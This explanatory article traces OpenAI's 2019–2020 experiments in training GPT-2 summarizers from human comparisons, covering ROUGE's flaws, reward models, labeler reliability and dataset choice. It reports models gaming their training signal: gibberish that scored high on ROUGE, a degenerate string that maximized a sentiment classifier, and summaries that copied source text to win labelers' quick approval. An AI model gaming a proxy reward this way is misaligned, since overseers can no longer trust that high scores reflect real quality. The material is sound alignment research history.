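# Summarization as OpenAI's test task for learning from human feedback, 2019–2020

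## Summaries, automatic scores and human preferences before 2019

In 2019 and 2020, a team at OpenAI trained language models to write short summaries that people would prefer. The team worked on AI safety and used summarization as a test task, chosen to show whether the training method worked rather than because the team needed summaries. In rough outline, people compare summaries, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the summarizer is trained to score well with that model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported the first experiment, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported the second.

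By 2019, summarization researchers already had standard datasets and a standard automatic score. The method of learning from human feedback came from earlier work on video games and simulated robots.

### Language models

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The model generates text by sampling a token from these probabilities, appending it and repeating.

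Pretraining means running this prediction exercise over a very large body of text and adjusting the network to make the actual next token more probable. The version of OpenAI's GPT-2 in the 2019 experiment had 774 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, and was pretrained on text from the web. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same exercise on a smaller set of examples of one task, such as articles paired with human-written summaries. To produce a summary, the model receives the article followed by the string "TL;DR:" and continues the text.

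This kind of fine-tuning trains a model to imitate human summaries. Stiennon and colleagues pointed out that the training objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking a different synonym. It also trains the model to imitate the bad summaries in the dataset along with the good ones.

### Where the reference summaries came from

An extractive summary copies sentences or phrases from the source, while an abstractive summary puts the content into new words. To train or grade systems that produce either kind, researchers want texts paired with human-written summaries, called reference summaries. Commissioning hundreds of thousands of these would be very expensive, so researchers looked for texts that people had already summarized.

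The news dataset CNN/DM was originally built to provide reading-comprehension questions. For *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) collected 93,000 articles from CNN's website and 220,000 from the Daily Mail's. Both publishers add a few bullet points to each story, and the researchers made about a million fill-in-the-gap questions by blanking out one name or other entity at a time in those bullets. A year later another group treated the bullets as a multi-sentence summary of the article, and CNN/DM became the usual benchmark for summarization.

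Journalists put the most newsworthy facts first, so copying an article's first three sentences, a baseline called lead-3, gives a decent summary without machine learning. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, asked people to mark the important sentences in 100 CNN/DM articles and found that nearly 60% of the important material was in the first third of the text. The best neural systems of the time scored only slightly higher than lead-3.

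The same researchers tested how far people agree on what belongs in a summary. Five people summarized each of 100 news articles and highlighted the sentences they had relied on. The articles averaged about 17 sentences. On average, three or more of the five people agreed on only 0.6 sentences per article, and all five agreed on only 0.03. A reference summary is thus one person's selection out of many defensible ones. About 4% of the reference summaries in the CNN/DM test set also contain stray links, placeholder text or web code. For example, one about a Manchester United midfielder ends with an invitation to read about the team's Christmas party.

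The Reddit dataset comes from Völske, Potthast and colleagues (2017), in *TL;DR*, who worked at the Bauhaus-Universität Weimar in Germany. On Reddit, a large discussion site, people who write long posts often finish with "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) and a short version. The Weimar group took 286 million posts and 1.6 billion comments from 2006 to 2016, kept those with one of 33 spellings of the tag, removed known bots and cut each text at the tag. Whatever came before the tag was the source and whatever came after it was the summary. That left about 4 million pairs. (Counts differ a little. The copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, holds 3,848,330, and Stiennon and colleagues put the number at about 3 million before filtering it much further themselves.)

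People wrote the summaries of their own posts, usually informally and about everyday matters. The median post is 269 words long and the median TL;DR is 22. Völske and colleagues judged 95% of 1,000 random pairs correct, but they noticed that many people use the TL;DR for something other than summarizing. For example, one poster describes a travel coffee kit and then uses the TL;DR to ask which grinder to buy. The group automatically identified 78,710 such question summaries.

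### ROUGE and its faults

Researchers could use reference summaries to grade systems by computer. The standard tool was ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), which Lin (2004) introduced in *ROUGE*. It measures the overlap between a system's summary and one or more human-written ones. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighboring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The usual ROUGE-1 score is twice the number of matching words divided by the total number of words in the two texts, so identical texts score 1.

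Suppose the reference reads "The council rejected the plan to close the library." One system writes "The council approved the plan to close the library," which is false but matches eight of the reference's nine words. It scores 0.89 on ROUGE-1 and 0.75 on ROUGE-2. Another system writes "Councillors voted to keep the library open," which is true but scores only 0.38 and 0.14, because the only words it shares with the reference are "to", "the" and "library".

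Real systems made errors of this sort. Kryściński and colleagues reproduce a news story about a teacher who tackled a teenage gunman. In an abstractive model's summary, the teacher "opened fire".

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Böhm and colleagues found that ROUGE, which measures word overlap, correlated only weakly (about 0.3) with people's ratings of individual CNN/DM summaries. Schluter argued in *The limits of automatic summarisation according to ROUGE* (2017) that the metric sets no natural upper bound on a system's quality and that even human writers cannot produce a summary that is optimal by ROUGE, so it is hard to say what score a good system should reach.

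Researchers kept using ROUGE despite all this largely because it is free. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) used automatic scores to try to reduce the number of human ratings an unbiased evaluation needs. They saved only 7–13% of the cost and proved that no other unbiased estimator could save more. Larger savings would require a better metric or a better way of asking people for ratings.

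Later work has not made ROUGE look more reliable. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) found in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* that conclusions about metrics from older datasets need not hold for modern systems, which is a reason for caution about any single correlation from before 2020. But in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) found that their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgment was near zero for pairs of systems whose scores differ by the small margins common in practice.

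Using ROUGE as a training target is riskier than using it to grade finished systems. The clearest evidence comes from Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a number (the reward) for each, and shifts toward the kind that receive higher rewards. They trained one version of their summarizer by imitation, one with ROUGE-L as the reward, and one on a mixture of the two objectives. Five online workers then rated each summary, for a set of 100 CNN/DM articles, from 1 to 10. ROUGE scores here are on a scale of 0 to 100.

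| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version with the highest ROUGE was by far the worst to read. Its summary of a story about the racing driver Jenson Button trails off into "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." but scored 50 on ROUGE-1, while the imitation model's summary of the same story scored 41.58. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries nearly always ran to the length limit and often broke off abruptly.

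I don't think ROUGE comes out of this experiment as worthless, though.

The mixed version beat plain imitation on every measure in the table. The damage came from optimizing the model for ROUGE without anything to keep its output in ordinary English.

### Learning a goal from comparisons

Safety researchers had met the same difficulty elsewhere, because nobody can write down a correct score for most things people want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), from a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The paper proposes learning the score from people's preferences.

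An agent, or policy, acts in a simulated world. A person watches two clips of its behavior, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. (A tie is allowed, and so is "can't tell".) A second network, now usually called a reward model, gives a number to each moment of a clip, and training adjusts those numbers until the totals predict the person's choices. If the totals for two clips are $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

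$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

When the reward model gives two clips equal totals, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A lead of 1 raises the chance for the higher-scoring clip to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings used to estimate the chance that one beats the other. Meanwhile, the policy trains by reinforcement learning on the reward model's numbers, and its newer behavior supplies new clips to compare. The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores.

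On simulated robot tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per game. The agent matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games but never got past the first level of Qbert. Each result with real human feedback comes from a single run. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which they saw no clear way to write a reward by hand. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their time.

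The method could fail in a way that matters for the later work when the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training. The reward model then had no data on behavior that emerged afterwards, and the policy sometimes learned to act oddly. In Pong, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

### Why safety researchers wanted language

Tasks such as backflips and Pong involve very little of what people care about. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell assume that human values are too complex for simple rules, so an AI system has to learn them from people's answers to many questions. They complain that safety research is often limited to video games, robotics and toy grid worlds, while problems on the human side might appear only in realistic discussion of value-laden questions. Ziegler and colleagues similarly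 argue for working with language because people use it to express complex values. OpenAI's blog post about their experiment, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), describes the aim as bringing safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans".

Another, longer-term reason was that comparisons work only if people can tell which output is better. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks into three levels of difficulty: those a person can demonstrate, those a person can only judge, and those a person cannot judge without help. For the last kind, it proposes debate. Two AI systems answer a question and then take turns arguing, and a person decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The arguments can raise points the judge had not thought of. For example, when asked where to go on vacation, one system says Alaska and the other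 says Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the second replies that expedited service takes two weeks.

Debate relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In an idealized mathematical version, where a fast algorithm replaces the human judge and both sides play perfectly, debate can settle any problem in the class PSPACE. Direct judging can settle only those in NP, which is thought to be a much smaller class. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, and whether it carries over to human judges is an empirical question. Irving and Askell warned that debate could amplify a judge's bias. Debate was still an open research program in 2025, when Buhl and colleagues, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, described how it might support an argument that an AI system is safe and what problems researchers would have to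 solve first.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) made the other proposal, amplification, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. When a question is too big, a person splits it into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person assembles the final answer. The model then learns to give that answer directly, which makes its copies more useful in the next round.

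Debate and amplification both need models that can handle language, but the 2018 experiments on them used none. The debate experiment used images of handwritten digits, with a simple classifier as the judge, because dialogue models were still far below human level. The amplification experiments used five toy algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a hand-coded program split up the problems in place of a person. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei noted that a realistic version might require a high-quality language model. This need for language models was not specific to summarization, and in the 2019 experiment the team also trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style.

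## The 2019 experiment and the models that learned to copy

Ziegler and colleagues posted their results on September 18, 2019. They had trained GPT-2 on human preferences for two stylistic writing tasks and two summarization tasks, one using Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and the other using CNN/DM news articles. The style tasks went well with few human judgments. Paid judges rated the summaries very highly, but the researchers found that the models were mostly copying sentences from the source.

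### How the training worked

A labeler read a text with four possible outputs and picked the best one. Offering four options rather than two made better use of the labeler's reading time. The researchers bought the judgments from Scale AI, a data-labeling company, and gave it short written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had judged themselves. In an earlier version, labelers rated each output from 1 to 10. The researchers dropped the ratings because they drifted as the model changed and because workers could pass the quality checks with simple tricks when most scores were 7s and 8s.

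The reward model started as a copy of GPT-2 with a new output layer that produces a single number. Its training used a four-option version of the formula from the Atari and robot experiments. If the outputs have scores $r_0$ to $r_3$, the predicted chance that the labeler picks output $b$ is

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}}$$

Another copy of GPT-2 served as the policy. It generated 2 million outputs during training, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, shifted it toward outputs with a higher reward. The researchers tried several times to use one network as both the policy and the reward model. But they had at most 60,000 judgments, compared with 2 million outputs, and could not keep a shared network good at both tasks without overfitting it to the judgments.

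The policy's reward was the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving away from the original GPT-2:

$$R = r - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of output $y$ for text $x$ under the policy, and $\rho(y\mid x)$ is its probability under the original GPT-2. The logarithm of their ratio, averaged over the policy's own outputs, is the KL divergence between the two models, measured in nats. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from GPT-2. For CNN/DM it was 0.1, so an output 1,000 times as probable under the policy as under GPT-2 lost about 0.7 points, on a scale where the scores of GPT-2's own outputs have a standard deviation of 1.

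Without the penalty, the policy learned to write gibberish. In one test, a classifier trained on Amazon reviews replaced the labelers and rewarded positive text. The unpenalized model responded to passage after passage from books with the same string, which ended "flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated this string 99.97% likely to be positive.

### Style needed only 5,000 judgments

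In the style tasks, the model continued a short book excerpt by about a sentence. Labelers picked the most "positive and happy" continuation in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other. After 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred the trained model to plain GPT-2 for 88% of excerpts in the first task and 86% in the second. A model trained on 20,000 comparisons was hardly any better.

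In one excerpt, three characters walk up to a constable at a police station. Plain GPT-2 begins the conversation with "Hello, can I help you?" In the continuation from the model trained on human feedback, the constable stands up and smiles, obviously pleased to see them. Labelers also preferred this model to one trained on the review classifier 77% of the time, so asking people was worthwhile even though an automatic score for cheerfulness already existed.

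In one run, a coding error reversed the reward, but the model was still trained to write natural English. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the excerpt. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any labeler stop a training run, much as workers on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line.

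### What the labelers preferred

For summarization, GPT-2 received up to 500 tokens of a post or article and wrote up to 75. The main human feedback model learned from 60,000 comparisons, twelve times as many as the style models needed, and never saw the reference summaries. The researchers compared it with a supervised baseline trained only on the reference summaries and with a combined model that had supervised training followed by human feedback. For each pair of systems, three labelers judged summaries of 1,024 texts, and the majority decided.

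| Human feedback model compared with | Preferred on TL;DR | Preferred on CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised baseline | 97% | 80% |
| Combined model | 80% | 74% |
| Reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Lead-3 | 45% | 40% |

The model beat human-written summaries almost every time on Reddit, but the last row of the table shows that it lost to lead-3, a baseline that copies the first three sentences. Lead-3 beat the reference summaries 97% of the time on TL;DR and 89% on CNN/DM. That is conceivable for news, where the important facts come first, but much stranger for Reddit, where about one in eight posts in the researchers' validation set begins with a word like "hi", "okay" or "so".

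The ROUGE scores conflicted with the labelers' judgments. The human feedback model scored below the supervised baseline on both datasets (16.8 against 17.5 on ROUGE-1 for TL;DR, and 37.4 against 39.5 for CNN/DM), and the combined model scored above both. ROUGE is too weak a metric for these scores to settle whether the labelers were right.

The amount of feedback also had an erratic effect. On TL;DR, the model trained on 60,000 comparisons beat the one trained on 15,000 on 79% of posts but lost to the one trained on 30,000 on 60%. Ziegler and colleagues attributed this to noise, since training runs varied a lot and repeating them with human labelers was expensive.

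### What the models had learned

The researchers then counted how many sentences in each model's summaries came word for word from the source. They also checked 30 summaries per model and dataset themselves, and judged a summary accurate if the source supported everything in it. The copying figures here are calculated from the sentence counts OpenAI published with the paper.

| Model | Sentences copied, TL;DR | Accurate, TL;DR | Sentences copied, CNN/DM | Accurate, CNN/DM |
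|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 4% | 6/30 | 8% | 6/30 |
| Supervised baseline | 3% | 8/30 | 16% | 19/30 |
| Combined model | 6% | 11/30 | 30% | 20/30 |
| Human feedback model | 71% | 26/30 | 98% | 29/30 |

Human writers rarely copied whole sentences, with rates of about 1% and 3% in the reference summaries. Some earlier summarization researchers had built copying mechanisms into their models, but the human feedback model had none and developed its extractive style through training alone.

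Thirty summaries is a small sample, but the gap between 26 and 8 on Reddit posts is much too wide to be due to chance. The models that used their own words often swapped names or joined parts of different sentences into false statements.

One of the paper's random samples shows both behaviors. A musician posting about the singer Emma Blackery first explains that the post was going to be a YouTube comment. The human feedback model skipped this explanation and copied the next four sentences, dropping one word. The supervised baseline wrote its own one-line summary, but inaccurately. It said the musician is jealous of Blackery's music and has no clue why, when the musician envies her ability and has no clue why her music is so moving.

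Skipping the YouTube remark was typical, which is why Ziegler and colleagues called the models "smart copiers". The human feedback model's summaries began with the first three words of the source for 28% of Reddit posts and 78% of news articles. When the source opened with a greeting or similar preamble, those figures fell to 0.2% and 1.4%. It's unclear how much of this the feedback taught, because GPT-2 also skipped preambles without fine-tuning.

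### Why labelers rewarded copying

Ziegler and colleagues gave two explanations. The simpler one is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers had told labelers to reject summaries containing information that wasn't in the text, but hadn't told them to mark down copying. GPT-2 already copied occasionally, and those summaries were accurate, so labelers following the instructions chose them and training made copying more common.

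Labelers preferred copied text to the reference summaries, which the researchers thought were accurate and captured the overall message better, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the preference. The researchers' other explanation was that labelers wanted to work quickly. A labeler has to read the whole text to check whether a summary is true and covers the main points, but can spot a copied sentence at a glance. OpenAI describes the shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it."

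The two explanations are compatible, and the evidence for the shortcut is indirect. Some of the reference summaries were bad. The musician's TL;DR was "Emma music gud yes very love magic", and a conscientious labeler could well prefer four copied sentences to that. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues examined similar choices on CNN/DM and found the labelers' preference for lead-3 over the reference summaries reasonable. On Reddit posts, however, the more closely supervised labelers of 2020 rated simple copying poorly, which suggests that the 2019 researchers were right to distrust the Reddit results.

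In *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023), two outside researchers, Thilo Hagendorff and Sarah Fabi, recommend that labelers first rate at least ten practice summaries adequately, including some purely extractive ones, and get feedback after each rating. They also recommend timing the labelers to find people who don't read the texts properly, which would have directly tested the shortcut explanation. The practice ratings seem more useful, since they would work even if the labelers had been careful but didn't know that copying was unwelcome.

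Ziegler and colleagues could not have found the problem from the labelers' scores, because the same workforce supplied both the training data and the final evaluation. Any habit the labelers shared counted as quality in both. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous" and printed samples so that readers could judge for themselves. They found the fault because they could read a post and judge its summary themselves. On a task where they had to rely on the labelers' judgment, beating human writers 96% of the time would have looked like a clear success.

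### Labels collected during training

The researchers collected judgments while the policy was still training, which they called online data collection. A reward model that has seen only GPT-2's original outputs may inaccurately score what the policy produces later, as had happened in Pong. So labelers kept judging new outputs, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. Training paused if the judgments fell behind schedule. Of the judgments due after the start, three-quarters had to be in by the halfway point.

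Online collection made no difference for the style tasks. For summarization, labelers preferred the online model to one trained only on judgments of GPT-2's original outputs for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, although the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. The offline model's summaries were also often inaccurate. Given the variation between runs and the doubts about the labelers, this is only moderate evidence that online collection was better.

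Collecting labels during training made quality control much harder. Scale usually had to return a judgment within about 30 minutes. To check its freelancers, it had a few trusted labelers judge outputs from the original GPT-2, then mixed the cases they agreed on into the freelancers' work as hidden test questions. Early in training, a freelancer couldn't tell a test question from a real one. As the policy changed, its summaries looked less like those in the test questions, so passing the tests became weaker evidence that a freelancer was judging the current summaries well. By the time Scale identified a poor labeler, some of that person's answers might already have been used to train the reward model. The researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a run had finished.

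They also measured agreement only afterwards. Two of the researchers judged 100 comparisons that five labelers had already answered. On TL;DR, the two researchers picked the same summary 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected from random choice among four. The paper's main text reports 46% agreement between researchers and labelers, but a more detailed table in the appendix lists 38% for that agreement and 46% for agreement among labelers. The main text's figure for the cheerfulness task also matches the table's figure for agreement among labelers, so 38% is probably correct for TL;DR.

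Even this check used only outputs from the original GPT-2, which rarely copied whole sentences, so it could not measure how much the researchers and labelers disagreed about the copied summaries that came to dominate training.

Some of the disagreement came from the task itself. One summary may be accurate but incomplete while another covers everything but gets a name wrong, and people can reasonably differ over which fault is worse. Hagendorff and Fabi point to the researchers' low agreement with each other, about 60% in 2019 and 73% in the 2020 experiment. The gap mostly reflects a higher rate of chance agreement in 2020, when people chose between two summaries and would agree half the time by chance. On a scale from chance (0%) to perfect agreement (100%), the researchers scored 48% in 2019 and 46% in 2020. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labelers to describe what is wrong with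 a summary, or to correct it, since two people who disagree about the worst fault may still agree that both faults are real.

The researchers proposed collecting comparisons in large batches. Labelers judge a batch of outputs from the current policy, and the researchers train the reward model on those judgments, then train the policy against the fixed reward model. The new policy supplies the next batch. The reward model still gets examples of newer behavior, but the labels can take much longer to arrive, which leaves time to find bad ones before training on them. Working in batches also lets the researchers debug one part of the system at a time, whereas in the online version a bug in any part broke the whole run.

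Collecting labels in batches would not have stopped the labelers from preferring copied text. It would only have given the researchers a chance to notice the preference, and they would still have had to compare the labelers' choices with their own. In 2020 the team collected labels in batches and made that comparison.

### A learned reward for news summaries

Another group was training summarizers on human judgments at the same time. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm and colleagues used ratings that other researchers had collected for 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN/DM articles. Each article had one human-written reference summary and four from automatic systems, and five online workers had rated each summary. Böhm's group turned the ratings into preferences between pairs of summaries and used these to train a small network on top of BERT, an existing language model that they left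 unchanged.

The learned reward correlated at 0.53 with people's ratings of individual summaries, compared with 0.30 for ROUGE-1. It could score a new summary without a reference summary. The group used it to train an extractive system, and five people rated the results for 30 articles on a scale from 1 to 3. The system averaged 2.52, while two earlier systems trained on ROUGE averaged 2.27 and 1.66. The system that averaged 1.66 had the highest ROUGE scores of the three. In a second test, on 20 articles, the group replaced the ROUGE reward with the learned one in a system that selects sentences and then rephrases them. That system's average rating rose from 1.75 to 2.20.

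These evaluations are small, but they support the idea that a modest number of human judgments can provide a better training target than ROUGE. They don't show whether people's ratings would have led a model that was free to rephrase to copy instead. The first system could only copy, and the second rephrased using a separate component that the learned reward never altered. The group also gave the extractive system a bonus for each of an article's first three sentences that it chose, after comparing several bonus sizes by reading the summaries. GPT-2 handled both selection and wording, so in the OpenAI experiment the labelers' choices could change whether the model copied at all.

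## Why the team kept summarization and trained on Reddit posts

In the 2019 experiment, the style tasks went well with 5,000 judgments each, while models trained on 60,000 judgments of summaries mostly copied from the source text. The team still dropped the style tasks and kept summarization. In the 2020 experiment, it trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used news articles only to test them.

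### The reasons the team gave

In the introduction to their paper, Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for choosing summarization. Language researchers had long studied it, and the team believed that the quality of a summary is subjective and hard to quantify without human judgments. In OpenAI's 2020 blog post about the experiment, the team repeated the second reason and called summarization a challenging problem.

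The second reason matters more for a test of human feedback. If an automatic score could grade summaries well, researchers could train a model on that score and would learn little from paying people to compare summaries.

Because summarization had a long research history, the team could use existing datasets and compare its models with published ones. For example, it trained a model to imitate the CNN/DM reference summaries, and the model's ROUGE scores were slightly better than the best from mid-2019. This was some evidence that the team's supervised baselines weren't artificially weak.

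Stiennon and colleagues also wrote that a summarization model's made-up facts are fairly low-risk and easy to spot, since a reader can check them against the original text. More capable AI systems will probably make subtler and more dangerous mistakes, so the team argued that researchers should learn to train models on what people want before that happens. The team did not present the low risk as a reason for choosing summarization, but it is an advantage of the test task whether or not it influenced the decision.

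The paper describes summary quality as subjective, but also calls deciding what makes a good summary "fairly straightforward". Both can be true if people broadly agree on what a summary is for but often disagree about which of two flawed summaries is better. The paper calls the decision straightforward in contrast to tasks where people disagree about the goal itself. For those tasks, the team thought that researchers probably shouldn't treat their own judgments as the standard, and that people affected by the technology should help set it. For summaries, the team was comfortable defining quality by its own judgments and training labelers to match them.

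Usefulness was also a factor. According to OpenAI's post, the short-term aim was to test whether human feedback could improve models on "useful tasks".

Paul Christiano, who led the team in 2020, explained his reasons for the wider research program in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Before 2017, he recalls, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical, so they weren't interested in the approach's deeper problems, such as what to do when people can't evaluate the consequences of an action. He worked on the basic method partly to get people working on those problems.

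Christiano considered language models the most important setting for this work. With help from Alec Radford, another OpenAI researcher, he built a prototype in mid-2017 using an older kind of language model, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI around then, was even more convinced of the importance of language and started the larger team that ran the 2019 experiment.

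Christiano describes the 2020 paper as "polishing the result to the point where it seemed to be production-ready", which helps to explain why the team stayed with the same task. Ziegler and colleagues had mostly blamed poor data for the disappointing summaries of 2019, and repeating the task with better data could test whether they were right. It wasn't a clean test, because the team also switched to much larger models. Christiano doesn't explain why the team originally picked summarization over other language tasks.

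Ajeya Cotra, an informed outsider, gave another explanation in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). She calls a task "fuzzy" if no simple rule or algorithm provides an adequate training signal. Go isn't fuzzy, because a program can learn from wins and losses, but giving health advice and summarizing Reddit posts are.

Cotra, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, also points out that the Reddit task already came with human demonstrations, the posters' TL;DRs. The team didn't list this among its reasons, but it used the TL;DRs both to train its first models and to judge the later ones. Christiano commented on a draft of Cotra's post, which makes her description of the task more credible, though it is still her interpretation.

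### Copying worked too well on news

CNN/DM was the more common benchmark, so training on it would have made the results easier to compare with other research. Stiennon and colleagues chose Reddit posts primarily because simple copying does so well on news. Their labelers rated the overall quality of CNN/DM summaries from 1 to 7:

| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Average rating |
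|---|---|---|
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5 | 316 | 5.92 |
| Lead-3 | 475 | 6.23 |

T5 is a Google language model, fine-tuned here on the CNN/DM reference summaries. Labelers rated its summaries above the reference summaries, which were almost exactly the same length. T5 also copied much more from the articles. By a measure based on pairs of neighboring words, 69% of a T5 summary overlapped with the article, compared with 37% of a reference summary.

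Lead-3 did best, with no training. Stiennon and colleagues pointed out that even a tie with the reference summaries would have made it unclear why anyone needs abstractive summarization, or sophisticated machine learning, for this dataset, because copying three sentences would have been as good as imitating the references perfectly.

Some of lead-3's advantage comes from its length. Longer summaries cover more of the article, and lead-3's were about 50% longer than the references. The team fitted a straight line to ratings against length and estimated that lead-3 would score 5.68 if its summaries averaged 314 characters, which would shrink the gap from 0.69 points to 0.14.

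I would not put much weight on the exact figure.

The estimate uses the slope for lead-3, where an extra 100 characters went with an extra 0.34 points. For the reference summaries, the slope was 0.14. At that rate, lengthening the references to 475 characters would raise their score to about 5.77, still almost half a point below lead-3. Length could therefore account for between a third and four-fifths of the gap, but the references score below lead-3 with either slope.

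The researchers were surprised that the references did so badly and wanted to rule out a mistake by the labelers. In 20 of 143 cases, labelers had rated lead-3 at least 3 points above the reference, while they had preferred the reference by a similar margin in only 7. Without the 20 cases, the references' relative score would rise by about 0.5 points. Excluding one side's worst results will always raise its score, but 0.5 points is most of the original gap, so a minority of very bad references accounted for much of it.

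The labelers' explanations for these 20 cases made sense to the researchers. Thirteen of the references omitted a key point from the article, and ten added information that wasn't in it, so at least three had both faults. This is probably because the publishers wrote these bullet points as highlights for a web page. The publishers often assumed that the reader had seen the headline, which the dataset leaves out. A labeler who sees only the article also can't tell whether added information is true or invented.

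In 2019, OpenAI had sided with the reference summaries over the labelers on both datasets. The check a year later undermines that view for some of the news references. It doesn't show how common errors are across CNN/DM, because the researchers were looking at the most extreme cases.

One reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that lists the paper as *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), asked whether lead-3 won because the learned models are ineffective on CNN/DM or because the dataset has systematic problems that make it unfit for serious research. The faulty references support the second explanation, but they can't fully explain the win, because lead-3 itself scored high, averaging 6.23 out of 7.

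Better reference summaries would not have made CNN/DM a good training dataset, because labelers would still have liked the first three sentences of each article. Training on their judgments would again have rewarded copying.

The dataset was more useful for testing. Its articles are more than twice as long as the Reddit posts and written in a very different style, so good ratings on them would suggest that a model had learned something more general than how to summarize Reddit posts. Labelers could also rate each summary directly from 1 to 7, so the test didn't depend on treating the reference summaries as the ideal.

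### What Reddit posts offered

Stiennon and colleagues report that simple copying did poorly on Reddit posts when people rated the summaries. One post printed in their paper shows why. A woman planning her wedding begins by saying that she isn't sure whether she wants advice or a rant, that she got engaged in March 2013, and that the planning has been a struggle from the start. A lead-3 summary, which copies only the first three sentences, would contain nothing more.

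The post is about a woman shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and on Friday she is supposed to look at dresses with her future mother-in-law. She worries that she will break down over not having a mother and cause offense. To summarize the post, a model has to find its main point and state it in a sentence or two.

Other evidence about copying on Reddit is less clear. The 2019 labelers had overwhelmingly preferred lead-3 to the posters' own TL;DRs. Better training for the labelers probably explains much of the change by 2020, although the team had also selected its posts more carefully. The larger of the two final reward models, trained on the 2020 labelers' choices, scored the reference summary above lead-3 only 56% of the time. The model's bias toward longer summaries would tend to help lead-3, so people may well have preferred the references more often than this,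 but the typical TL;DR was still hardly a high standard.

The team filtered the dataset in ways that also made the summaries easier to judge. It kept only posts from forums that the general public could understand and removed any post longer than 512 tokens, or very roughly 380 words. It also required the reference summary to be between 24 and 48 tokens, or about 18 to 36 words. The team chose this narrow range to limit the effect of summary length, which makes the CNN/DM ratings hard to interpret. These and other filters left 123,169 posts.

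About two-thirds of the Reddit posts were about relationships. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that such a fairly specific domain raised concerns about how general the models were. They also warned that Reddit posts often contain offensive or biased material, which a model trained to summarize them can reproduce.

### The labels were not cheap

The team wrote, in roughly these terms, that it chose summarization because the task was hard enough for evaluation to matter. The idea that it also chose the task because it was cheap to label is an inference, and labeling was cheap at most per judgment.

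The posts and summaries were short, and a labeler doesn't need any expertise to decide whether 30 words capture a story about a bad date. The team's figures also allow a rough estimate of the time involved. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons and wrote that the training set took "thousands of labeler hours". If that means between 2,000 and 10,000 hours, the average comparison took between two and nine minutes. (The hours may include other work, such as training, in which case the comparisons themselves were quicker.)

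Even two minutes is longer than most people would need to read a post of this length, but before seeing the post, labelers also wrote down what they took each summary to mean. This helped reveal ambiguities they might have missed if they had read the post first.

Stiennon and colleagues described their data collection as expensive compared with earlier work. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than per summary, which removed the incentive to rush that the researchers suspected had spoiled the 2019 data. The researchers also spent a lot of their own time reading summaries, training the contractors and discussing difficult cases with them.

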